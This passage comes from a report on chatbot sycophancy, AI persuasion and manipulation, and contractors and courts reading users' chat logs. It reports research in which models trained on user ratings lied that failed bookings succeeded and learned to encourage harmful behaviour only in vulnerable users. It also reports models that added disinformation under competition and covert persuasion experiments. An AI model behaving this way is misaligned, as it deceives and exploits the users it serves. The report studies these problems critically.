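Removing user ratings would not solve the problem, because annotators can reward agreement too. The largest overall gap in the preference data came from HH-RLHF, whose judges were paid crowdworkers. By 2022, three years before the GPT-4o update, researchers had described sycophancy as a product of human-feedback training. User ratings are a particular worry because the person giving the rating is also the one being flattered and has a stake in the answer.

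### Remedies

The best-supported remedy is to penalise sycophancy directly during training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests with real traffic, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

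Those reductions are large but relative, and OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates. They also cover only what its scoring system recognises as sycophancy. In Jain and colleagues' forum test, 41% of GPT-5.1's answers still contained no hint of blame. Encouragingly, that model's answers did not become significantly more agreeable when it knew the user, but all 14 models in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, including the later GPT-5.2, shifted upwards. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65–80%.

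A developer that wants to keep user ratings can limit what they reward. Lowering w helps only until some other change moves the threshold. A stricter rule would let approval decide only between replies whose primary scores are nearly equal. With the original numbers for Ruth, the flattering reply scores 0.15 lower on the primary reward, so its popularity would not count. This resembles Han and colleagues' untested proposal to reward hearts only when a reply is also helpful. The stricter rule fails if the primary reward doesn't give bad advice a lower score.

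Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative annotators and checking how often preference data rewards agreement with mistaken claims. The small gap in Community Alignment suggests that the choice of annotators and instructions matters, but the researchers did not train a model on rebalanced data. Rewriting the instructions for AI judges is easy, and no developer should tell a judge to reward replies that leave factual errors uncorrected. The benefit may be modest, since judges instructed to favour the opposites of the 20 values reduced inappropriate agreement by only about one point compared with a neutral judge.

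To limit sycophancy that comes from memory, a developer could leave out the profile when a user asks for a verdict on her own conduct. Inappropriate agreement also rose less, by 2.4 points instead of 7, when a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message. But leaving out everything would be a mistake in Ruth's case, because a candid adviser needs to remember her two months' savings. It would be better to keep facts that bear on the decision and drop descriptions of her personality and opinions, though neither study tested this.

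Users can try to reduce sycophancy themselves. In Noshin and colleagues' data, about 8% of the discussions concerned custom instructions or prompts meant to reduce flattery, and some users recommended asking neutral questions that don't reveal the answer the user hopes for. Ruth could ask for the strongest reasons to stay in her job. The evidence that these techniques work is mostly anecdotal, and people who believe the chatbot is already being objective are the least likely to learn about them.

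Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces will solve the problem, because users prefer and return to chatbots that affirm them. They want regulators to require tests for sycophancy before release. Georgetown Law (2025) similarly proposes independent audits and public disclosure. Market pressure does sometimes help. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, and some of the Reddit users had switched to other chatbots. But this pressure mostly discourages flattery that people notice. An outside test could include questions like Ruth's, where the flattering answer sounds sensible and the user would probably be grateful for it.

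## What conversation data adds to a model's power to persuade

A persuasive chatbot changes what the user thinks or does, while a sycophantic one goes along with what the user already thinks. Persuasion can be good, since people often ask for advice because they want better reasons than their own. But a developer that learned from its conversation logs how to change minds could use that knowledge for sales or politics as easily as for health.

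### Persuasion, manipulation and a trip to the doctor

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes manipulation as influence that exploits vulnerabilities or conceals its purpose, and so undermines a person's free choice. Persuading someone with reasons leaves that choice free, because the person can check the reasons and reject them.

The line is hard to draw when frightening people would do them good. Suppose Martin, who is 51, has told an assistant over several months that his father died of bowel cancer, that he hates hospitals, and that he lies awake wondering what would happen to his young daughter without him. One evening he mentions three weeks of rectal bleeding and asks which cream to buy. He ought to see a doctor, and the assistant could use the fears he has described to persuade him.

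The assistant could remind him of his father's illness, explain that it raises his own risk and that early treatment works far better than late treatment, and add that the cause may well be harmless. This would scare him, but with facts relevant to his decision. Asking him to picture his daughter at his funeral might work better, but he would learn nothing about the bleeding from it.

A friend might bring up Martin's daughter too, and he might be grateful afterwards. A useful test is whether the assistant could explain what it was doing without spoiling the effect. It could tell Martin that it mentioned his father because his father's illness raises his own risk, and the point would be just as persuasive. But he would probably be angry to hear that it mentioned his daughter because he had said she keeps him awake. Mentioning her would pass the test if he had asked the assistant to remind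 him of her whenever he neglected his health. Even the accurate reply about his father would become manipulative if the assistant then steered him to a clinic that pays the developer without telling him it was doing so.

If Martin writes a week later that he has seen a doctor, his message will be logged as a success no matter which reply he got. A model trained on such successes would learn to give the reply that worked more often.

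### How persuasive models are without logs

Logs could make a model more persuasive by providing it with information about the individual user, giving the developer examples of replies that changed minds, or letting the developer run experiments on its users. Any gain would add to models' already considerable ability to persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change participants' views on British policies or get them to give to charity, in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The AI systems shifted views by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted them by about 8, even though they were paid to prepare and offered cash prizes.

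The AI systems' advantage seems to come mainly from making many claims quickly, which does not require stored data about the user. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human message lengths and typing speeds, an AI made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were also bad at noticing which claims were false.

Among people who answered a second survey 5 to 10 months later, the effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. A chatbot used every day could repeat its arguments before their effect wore off, so a study of a single conversation might underestimate how much a developer could persuade people.

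### What a model gains from knowing the user

The best-known evidence that personal data helps a model persuade comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 820 people in the United States took part in short online debates on questions such as whether to keep the penny in circulation. Their opponent was either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In some debates the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

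Debating GPT-4 when it had the data raised the odds of moving towards the opponent's view by 81.7%, compared with debating a person who didn't have the data. Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.3%, which could be due to chance. The final version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), has 900 participants and reports the first figure as 81.2%.

Other researchers have misread this number. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, cites it as the gain over a persuader without personal data. But the comparison was with human opponents, so the figure combines the effect of the data with the effect of debating GPT-4. Dividing the two results from the first version gives a rough estimate for the data alone:

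1.817 / 1.213 ≈ 1.50

That is 50% higher odds, with a wide margin of error because each of these conditions had only 150 debates. Odds also make the change sound larger than it is. In the final version, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than the human opponents 64.4% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect from personalisation. Nearly 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about political issues. The researchers tried giving the model the person's initial opinion and reasons, training it on data that also included facts such as age and party, and using a personalised reward model to choose its replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point. Telling a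 model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive.

The two studies' results differ partly because one is in odds and the other in points on a scale, which are not comparable. Chance may also explain some of the gap, since small studies often overestimate effects. The design probably mattered as well. Salvi and colleagues told participants which side to argue, so their arguments were a poor guide to their beliefs, and a demographic profile could supply some of the missing information. In the British study, people gave their own views, so a model without a profile could still respond to their actual objections, which left less for personal data to add.

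The larger study is the better guide for political arguments. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes similarly mixed results in earlier research, where messages matched to people's personality or values were sometimes more persuasive than generic ones, but large studies found little benefit from targeting.

None of this research used the kind of data a developer holds. Knowing Martin's age and party would hardly help an assistant persuade him to see a doctor, but knowing about his father's cancer would. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used data closer to that. In it, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot received summaries of each person's earlier conversations in one group, a profile based on a long survey in another, and neither in the third.

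Participants noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of overreliance. After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than the non-personalised group. One of the two personalised chatbots had no memories yet, so the instruction to personalise may have been enough to make people less willing.

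Two results suggest that memory might still increase a chatbot's influence. The group whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations accepted slightly more of its *plausible* suggestions, and the number of personal details they disclosed grew faster from day to day. If the second result holds up, memory would encourage users to supply the personal details that a manipulative chatbot needs. Both results could be due to chance, because Akbulut and colleagues measured many outcomes and did not correct these two for multiple comparisons. The chatbot also wasn't trying to persuade participants of anything in particular.

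So personal data seems to add little to a political argument. It would be most likely to matter in a personal decision like Martin's, but there appears to be no published test in which a model that has months of someone's real chats tries to change such a decision.

### Training on what changed minds

The 2025 British study also tested whether a model could learn from past conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations, using opinions measured before and after each one, to predict how far a person's opinion would shift. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to shift the person's opinion the most.

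On two Llama models, choosing among drafts added 2.32 points, more than five times the gain from personalisation. The smaller model rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of the much larger GPT-4o. For models that OpenAI and xAI had already trained extensively, the average gain was only 0.63 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

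Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no detectable effect on persuasion. One likely reason is that some conversations succeed because the other person is easy to persuade, and copying those teaches nothing. People also learned little from this sort of data. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave elite debaters two four-hour sessions to study their own old transcripts, which showed how much each conversation had shifted the other person's view. The debaters improved by one point, which could be chance.

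Choosing the most persuasive replies also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. False claims were probably a by-product, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI did not aim for this larger shift. It trained GPT-4o partly on users' choices between replies, but there is no public evidence on whether that caused the change.

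A product's logs may show actions, such as purchases, but they rarely contain opinions measured before and after a chat. Prompting an action may take different skills from changing an opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 people in which AI raised the share who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were not correlated. A model trained on sales or signatures might therefore become good at getting them without changing many minds.

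#### Learning whom to manipulate

Ratings are the outcome that developers collect most often. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other models. In one setting, the chatbot learned to say that a ticket booking had gone through when it had failed with an error the user could not see. In another, a therapy chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour, such as taking drugs, in users who wanted approval for it.

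The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from details in the conversation and encouraged them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. An invented example shows why training would lead there:

| Chatbot's behaviour | Thumbs-up from most users (98%) | Thumbs-up from vulnerable users (2%) | Overall |
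|---|---|---|---|
| Candid with everyone | 70% | 30% | 69.2% |
| Encourages everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only vulnerable users | 70% | 90% | 70.4% |

Targeting the vulnerable users gets the best score, but only by 1.2 percentage points. A developer looking at the average score would see a slight improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the problem because they contained none of the cues that triggered it.

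Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

These results show what training on bad ratings can do, but not how many real people give such ratings, because the researchers designed the simulated users to give them. The descriptions of the vulnerable users also hinted that they were gullible, although Williams and colleagues report that the result did not depend on this. Real users seldom describe themselves that way, but a long chat history might reveal that they are gullible.

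In later research on real users, Claude users who had adopted false beliefs gave high ratings, which makes it plausible that some people reward replies that harm them. But no one seems to have publicly demonstrated a chatbot that learned from real users' ratings to pick out the vulnerable ones.

#### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over customers, voters and social media users. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote competing pairs of messages about real products, candidates and news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 different characters, who explained their thoughts and picked a winner. The researchers trained each model on its winning messages and, in a second version, also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts. These are some results from the second version:

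| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models learned to add appealing details, even though El and Zou had told them to stay truthful. One sales pitch said that a watch case was silicone, which the product description did not mention, and a post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78.

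The headline figures sound more dramatic because they are relative. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is the Qwen result in the third row. The 14% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches out of 1,024. The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the two numbers come from different models. In the last row, disinformation fell while the model became more popular. Competition for approval often made these models less honest, but usually only slightly.

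Simulated audiences may like different things from real ones, but El and Zou also tested pairs of sales pitches on real people. The trained Llama model's pitch won 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, which is almost exactly the simulated win rate. El and Zou did not run this check for elections or social media, where the increases in disinformation were larger.

### Experiments that only a developer can run

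Outside researchers have to recruit people, pay them to talk to a chatbot and tell them they are in a study. A developer could compare two ways of giving advice among people who already use and trust its product, and follow them for months. It could also detect very small effects, such as a difference of 0.01 standard deviations, which takes about 160,000 people per version by the rule of thumb for comparing survey scores. With that many people, it could find the 2% who respond differently from everyone else.

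The closest outside attempt suggests that covert political persuasion would be difficult. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for ordinary tasks. Participants who already used another AI could import a description of their preferences. After four weeks, the researchers instructed the chatbot to argue subtly against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others used the normal chatbot for another eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

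Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a hypothetical ballot measure, those effects would shift the vote by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The main obstacle to covert persuasion was a lack of openings to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it, so the researchers added suggested topics and an economics news story to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% of the covert group never saw a mention.

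Chat logs can help predict which users will give a chatbot the most chances to raise a subject. Velez and colleagues made this prediction by rerunning participants' earlier chats with the covert instruction. The top third of participants by predicted chances had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded. A passing mention seems to be a weak argument however often it comes up. People in the covert group also found the chatbot more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so the tactic has a commercial cost.

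This study tested one restrained instruction on one issue. A developer could train the model itself to persuade, or run hundreds of experiments to find wording that persuades people without driving them away. It could use its logs to check whether people were leaving.

Politics is also an unusually hard case for persuasion because most people rarely bring it up, whereas Martin himself asked about his bleeding and shoppers ask what to buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose among five books, so they would have picked a sponsored one 20% of the time by chance. In the most effective of five conditions, 61.1% did. A developer that sells advertising has an obvious reason to run such experiments.

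There appears to be no public evidence that any developer has trained a model on its logs to change users' beliefs. Developers including Meta and OpenAI have trained models on user data to raise engagement and approval, and getting people to come back every day also changes their behaviour. In the best-known case of a chatbot pushing a political claim, xAI's Grok began in May 2025 to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. That case did not obviously involve logs. A company can push a view without using logs by changing the chatbot's instructions, although users quickly notice anything that crude.

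### How developers test for manipulation

In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation as one of four areas with risk tiers.

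Fortune (2025) quoted a critic who called the April change a mistake, given how persuasive models were becoming, and an unnamed safety researcher who thought it reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release. Later experiments partly support both views. Researchers can measure a model's persuasiveness quite precisely in a survey, but Velez and colleagues' results suggest that those measurements are poor predictors of how much a model will influence people in ordinary use.

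Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The category covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still includes it. A review of that version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, notes that the framework relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

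Google DeepMind has also published its tests. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covers public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, Britain and India. Researchers measure people's attitudes, randomly assign them to a comparison without AI or to a model that steers them, and measure their attitudes and behaviour afterwards (Google DeepMind, 2026). They assess efficacy, which is how far the model changes what people believe and do, and propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative tactics.

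Martin's case shows why it is a good idea to measure both efficacy and propensity. If the reply about his daughter's funeral got him to the doctor, it would get full marks on a test of efficacy but could lose marks on a test of propensity.

But Google's framework puts manipulation under misuse, which suggests a person who deliberately uses a model against others. The chatbot that learned to target 2% of its simulated users did so from ordinary ratings, without anyone misusing it. A test with users it knows little about might not reveal this behaviour, which depends on what the chatbot can tell about the user. A better test would send the same question about bleeding from several accounts, one with Martin's memories and others with different fears or none, and compare the tactics in the replies. Developers that train on user ratings should also inspect replies to the kinds of conversation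 they trained on, because those contain cues that a general test leaves out. Outsiders cannot make this second check without access to the training data.

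## When people read users' conversations

Outside researchers can't see the chats that developers train on, but many other outsiders read users' conversations. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media revealed that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Lawyers for newspapers suing OpenAI have won access to millions more conversations.

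Access to raw conversations means being able to read what the user and the chatbot wrote, instead of a count or a description of a cluster. Removing Ruth's name does not change this, because the reader still learns that she cannot stand her job and has two months' savings. People mostly get such access for one of these reasons:

| Reason | Who reads | What the developer removes first | What it tells the user |
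|---|---|---|---|
| Rating replies | Contractors | Account names, and any personal details that software catches | General statements in policies and help pages |
| Reviewing possible misuse | A few authorised staff | Little, since they may have to act against the account | General statements in policies |
| Fixing a fault | Support staff or engineers | Perhaps nothing, if the fault lies in the text | Usually the user has asked for help |
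| Obeying a court | The other side's lawyers and consultants | Names, passwords and similar details | Public statements about the case |

Safety reviewers need to know whose conversation they are reading so that they can ban a fraudster or warn a hospital about a stolen password. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that when the company uses its aggregate analysis tool for safety work, a few authorised staff can link the results to accounts. Similarly, if Ruth complains that ChatGPT keeps cutting off her letter, an engineer may have to open the letter to find out why. She would probably expect that, but she might not expect the engineer to see what she wrote about her savings.

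### Project Lily

The contractors' work is called Project Lily internally. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes it using leaked documents and real prompts. Contractors may see a whole conversation, and they rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies. They check whether a reply answers the question and look for condescension, emojis, stock AI phrases and sycophancy, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). ChatGPT must not pretend to have a human life, for example by writing "as a chef, I like to". One reviewer called the job "very rote" and complained that the rules kept changing and often contradicted each other. The job paid more than $50 an hour.

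If 500 contractors each read 50 conversations a day for 250 days, they would read 6.25 million a year. Even if every conversation came from a different person, that would be about 0.7% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users. Any one user's conversations would probably go unread that year, but the contractors could still read conversations from millions of people.

OpenAI hides usernames from the contractors and first runs the text through Privacy Filter, a model it released in April 2026. The model looks for and masks names, addresses, account numbers, private dates and other personal data (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026). OpenAI warns on the model's page that it can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). It is therefore less reliable on short chats.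 OpenAI acknowledged to 404 Media that sensitive details can still get through.

The contractors can also see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. The summary makes the filter less effective because it gathers ordinary facts from months of chats in one place. A contractor who lived in Ruth's town might recognise her from her occupation and plans, even without seeing her name.

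However, the summary can help reviewers judge a response. A contractor who reads only "trust your instincts" cannot tell whether ChatGPT ignored the savings Ruth had mentioned a week earlier. User profiles also made many models more sycophantic in published tests, so a reviewer checking for sycophancy needs to see what information the model had about the user.

So Ruth's loss of privacy would have served a purpose that most users would support. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had good reason to want judges other than the people being flattered. However, contradictory instructions will make the contractors' ratings inconsistent.

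But OpenAI could have pursued the same aim with chats from people who had knowingly agreed to share them. Volunteers would differ from other users, and people with the most sensitive problems might be the least willing to take part. This matters because sycophancy seems to be most common in personal conversations. OpenAI could find the missing subjects by comparing the volunteers' chats with aggregate figures for all users, and fill some of the gaps with artificial conversations. The results would be less realistic, but that seems acceptable if it avoids showing people's secrets to strangers without their knowledge.

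When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats, the company did not answer. After publication, it pointed to a help page, according to Constantin. OpenAI's policy says that a limited number of authorised staff and trusted service providers may access content for purposes including improving its models, Tech Times UK reports. A careful reader could infer from this that contractors might read a chat, but someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine it.

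That month, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action. They allege that OpenAI misled them about their privacy, because "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). In August, OpenAI had argued that a woman who accused it of disclosing her queries to Meta and Google had consented by accepting its terms and privacy policy, which state that prompts may go to third parties (MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). It may well make the same argument in the class action.

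### Defaults and time limits

Like OpenAI, Anthropic uses human review to improve its models, the company told 404 Media. Constantin reports that it does so only for users who have turned the setting on, and that it removes account identifiers first. Google's Gemini displays a notice that humans review some saved chats. This notice is the plainest of the three because users don't have to work out what "service providers" might do.

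ChatGPT's training setting is on by default. Turning it off presumably also keeps a chat out of Project Lily, since the project exists to improve the models. People could still read the chat in a safety review or under a court order.

Anthropic trains on consumers' chats if they have opted in, but its policy also lists chats that users submit as feedback and chats Anthropic has flagged for breaking its rules. If a nurse's questions about overdoses set off a classifier, Anthropic could therefore train on those chats even though she had said no to training.

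If the user allows training, Anthropic also keeps chats for longer, up to five years instead of the usual 30 days. OpenAI keeps chats until the user deletes them, and normally erases them within 30 days of deletion. A chat stored for five years is exposed to theft, court orders and policy changes for about 60 times as long as one stored for 30 days.

### Whether an unnoticed setting is consent

A person who consents to something knows what it is, could refuse without losing much, and does something to show agreement. ChatGPT users can turn off the training setting without losing anything, but they are poorly informed about what they are agreeing to. *Your AI chatbot history is being collected and used* (2026), a newsletter from the advocacy group Project Liberty, reports that OpenAI's privacy policy runs to about 3,000 words and Anthropic's to about 5,000, yet most people click "accept" in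 under five seconds. At 240 words a minute, the two policies would take about 12 and 21 minutes to read.

No published survey appears to measure how many users know about the training settings. Suppose that 5% do, and that half of those turn training off. The developer could truthfully announce that 97.5% of its users allow training, even though the users who made a choice were evenly split. Users who look for privacy settings probably care more about privacy than most, so the share of all users who would refuse may be well below half. A developer could estimate that share by asking a random sample of users a plain question, such as "May a contractor read this conversation?"

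Developers can defend the default by pointing out that volunteers are unrepresentative, so a model trained only on their chats would serve everyone else less well. That is a good reason to want the data, but it doesn't show that users have agreed to provide it.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, does not count silence or a pre-ticked box as consent. It also lets companies process data on other grounds, including a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the interests of the people concerned, who then have a right to object. An opt-out that few people notice makes more sense as a way to object than as consent. The right to object is useful, but a company that relies on such an opt-out should not claim that its users agreed.

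Opting in is better in principle, but a lot depends on how the screen presents the choice. If the switch is already on when new terms appear above a large "accept" button, many people will leave it on without thinking.

Even perfect consent from Ruth would not cover the other people she mentions in her chats. Suppose she names her manager and writes that the manager drinks at work. The manager never accepted OpenAI's terms and does not know that the conversation exists. People have always complained about their managers to friends, but a contractor may read a complaint made in a chat.

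Anthropic's policy covers people who do not use Claude. Depending on where they live, they can ask what personal data the company has about them, object to its use, or ask for its deletion. Where the GDPR applies, Anthropic promises a reply within a month, or three months for complicated requests. But the manager would first have to suspect that somebody had mentioned him. Anthropic would then have to search other people's chats for his name, which would itself be an intrusion, and it might not find him if it had removed the names. Masking names before anyone reads or trains on a chat would protect him better than rights he is unlikely to use.

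### What European law requires

The most relevant European ruling, *EDPS v SRB*, arose from a bank failure and did not involve AI. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that handles failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors. It invited their comments and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them it would share comments with Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed.

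*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises the ruling. The Court held that coded text may not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the writers. But the duty to inform people arises when an organisation collects their data, so it depends on whether that organisation can identify them. The SRB therefore had to tell people that Deloitte would receive their data, even if Deloitte could not identify them. The Court also held that a personal opinion is necessarily closely linked to the person who expresses it. It sent the case back to a lower court.

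The ruling interprets a regulation for EU institutions, but the law firm Clifford Chance (2025) considers it relevant to the GDPR too. OpenAI knew whose message it was when Ruth sent it, so if she lives in Europe, it cannot argue that it had no duty to tell her about the contractors because they don't know who she is.

Constantin draws the same conclusion, which seems correct but does not establish that OpenAI broke the law. The GDPR lets a company name categories of recipients instead of each one, and OpenAI's policy mentions service providers. A regulator or court would have to decide whether that is clear enough for users to understand that a stranger may read their chats.

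Regulators have penalised OpenAI only once over the launch of ChatGPT. In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. It found that OpenAI had trained its models on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, had not given people enough information, had not reported a data breach to the Garante and had not checked users' ages. A court in Rome annulled the fine on March 18, 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026), though Constantin cited it that September as if it still stood.

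The court annulled the Garante's decision because OpenAI had acquired a recognised Irish base in February 2024, while the case was still open. Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU normally deals with the regulator in the country where it has its main office, so the Garante should have passed the case to the Irish regulator. The court did not decide whether the Garante's findings were right.

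The Garante achieved more with its temporary ban on ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. Within weeks, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, introduced age checks and let users opt out of training, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The ban is therefore one reason Ruth has a training setting.

### When a court orders disclosure

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training on their articles without permission. They want to know how often ChatGPT reproduces or replaces their work, and users' conversations are the obvious evidence.

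In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user asked for their deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). A user who deleted a chat that June would no longer have seen it in her history, but OpenAI would have kept a copy. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the obligation ended on September 26, but The New York Times still wanted OpenAI to keep some data from April to September.

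The parties also fought over how many chats the publishers' lawyers could examine. OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion. The publishers later asked for 120 million but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search that sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' works. Judge Wang rejected this, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026 (National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026)). Chats that contain no newspaper text still matter because they can show whether ChatGPT competes with the publishers more generally.

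Judge Stein accepted that users have "sincere" privacy interests, but thought that the small sample, the removal of identifying details and a confidentiality order protected them well enough. He also distinguished users from people whose phones were tapped, because users "voluntarily submitted" their messages to OpenAI. That distinction is partly fair, since Ruth knew she was writing to a company's machine, whereas a wiretapped caller doesn't know that anyone is recording. But sending a message to OpenAI doesn't mean agreeing to let a newspaper's lawyers read it.

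The sample is a random selection of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. The law firm Anderson Kill says that it leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and business accounts, and that it is unclear how thoroughly OpenAI removed personal details. OpenAI had kept tens of billions of conversations. If the total was 40 billion, the sample included one in 2,000. The risk is negligible for someone who used ChatGPT once, but a person who started ten chats a week throughout those two years would have had about a 40% chance of having at least one in the sample.

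OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) told users that only the Times' outside lawyers and their technical consultants would see the chats, and promised that the company would push for a secure viewing environment. OpenAI's objection to handing over so many unrelated conversations was reasonable, though it also had an interest in resisting because the chats could help its opponents. OpenAI has since said it complied with the order.

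The publishers allege that OpenAI deleted so much from the sample that the court called it unusable, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. If so, removing private details, which was meant to make disclosure acceptable, also ruined the evidence. In March, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it began filtering out copied articles and books (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). With the original sample, the total is 108 million, more than five times the number OpenAI had warned its users about.

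In July, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for misrepresenting what it could search, according to The New York Times (2026), which was reporting on its own case. They say OpenAI already had some 78 million anonymised conversations and had used them internally to study copyright infringement. If they are right, OpenAI's claim that searching conversations would be too burdensome looks weak. Its privacy objection would be weakened less, because users lose more privacy when their chats go to a company's opponents than when they stay inside the company. In early November, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether OpenAI's training was lawful, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

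OpenAI's long-term plan includes encrypting messages on users' devices so that nobody else can read them, "even OpenAI". Software would look for safety problems, and only serious ones, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small team of vetted reviewers. A court could not obtain much from the encrypted chats. Contractors could not rate them for sycophancy, so OpenAI would have to ask users like Ruth to share their chats.

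## Who controls what a developer learns about its users

OpenAI could still learn a great deal about people like Ruth from aggregate analysis even if no contractor read another chat. Controlling general findings drawn from many chats is separate from controlling access to the conversations. It means deciding who in the company may see a finding, what they may do with it, and whether anyone outside hears about it. Filters, minimum cluster sizes and access logs protect conversations, but they don't stop a finding that contains nothing private. The company can use such a finding for or against the people it describes.

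### One finding in four departments

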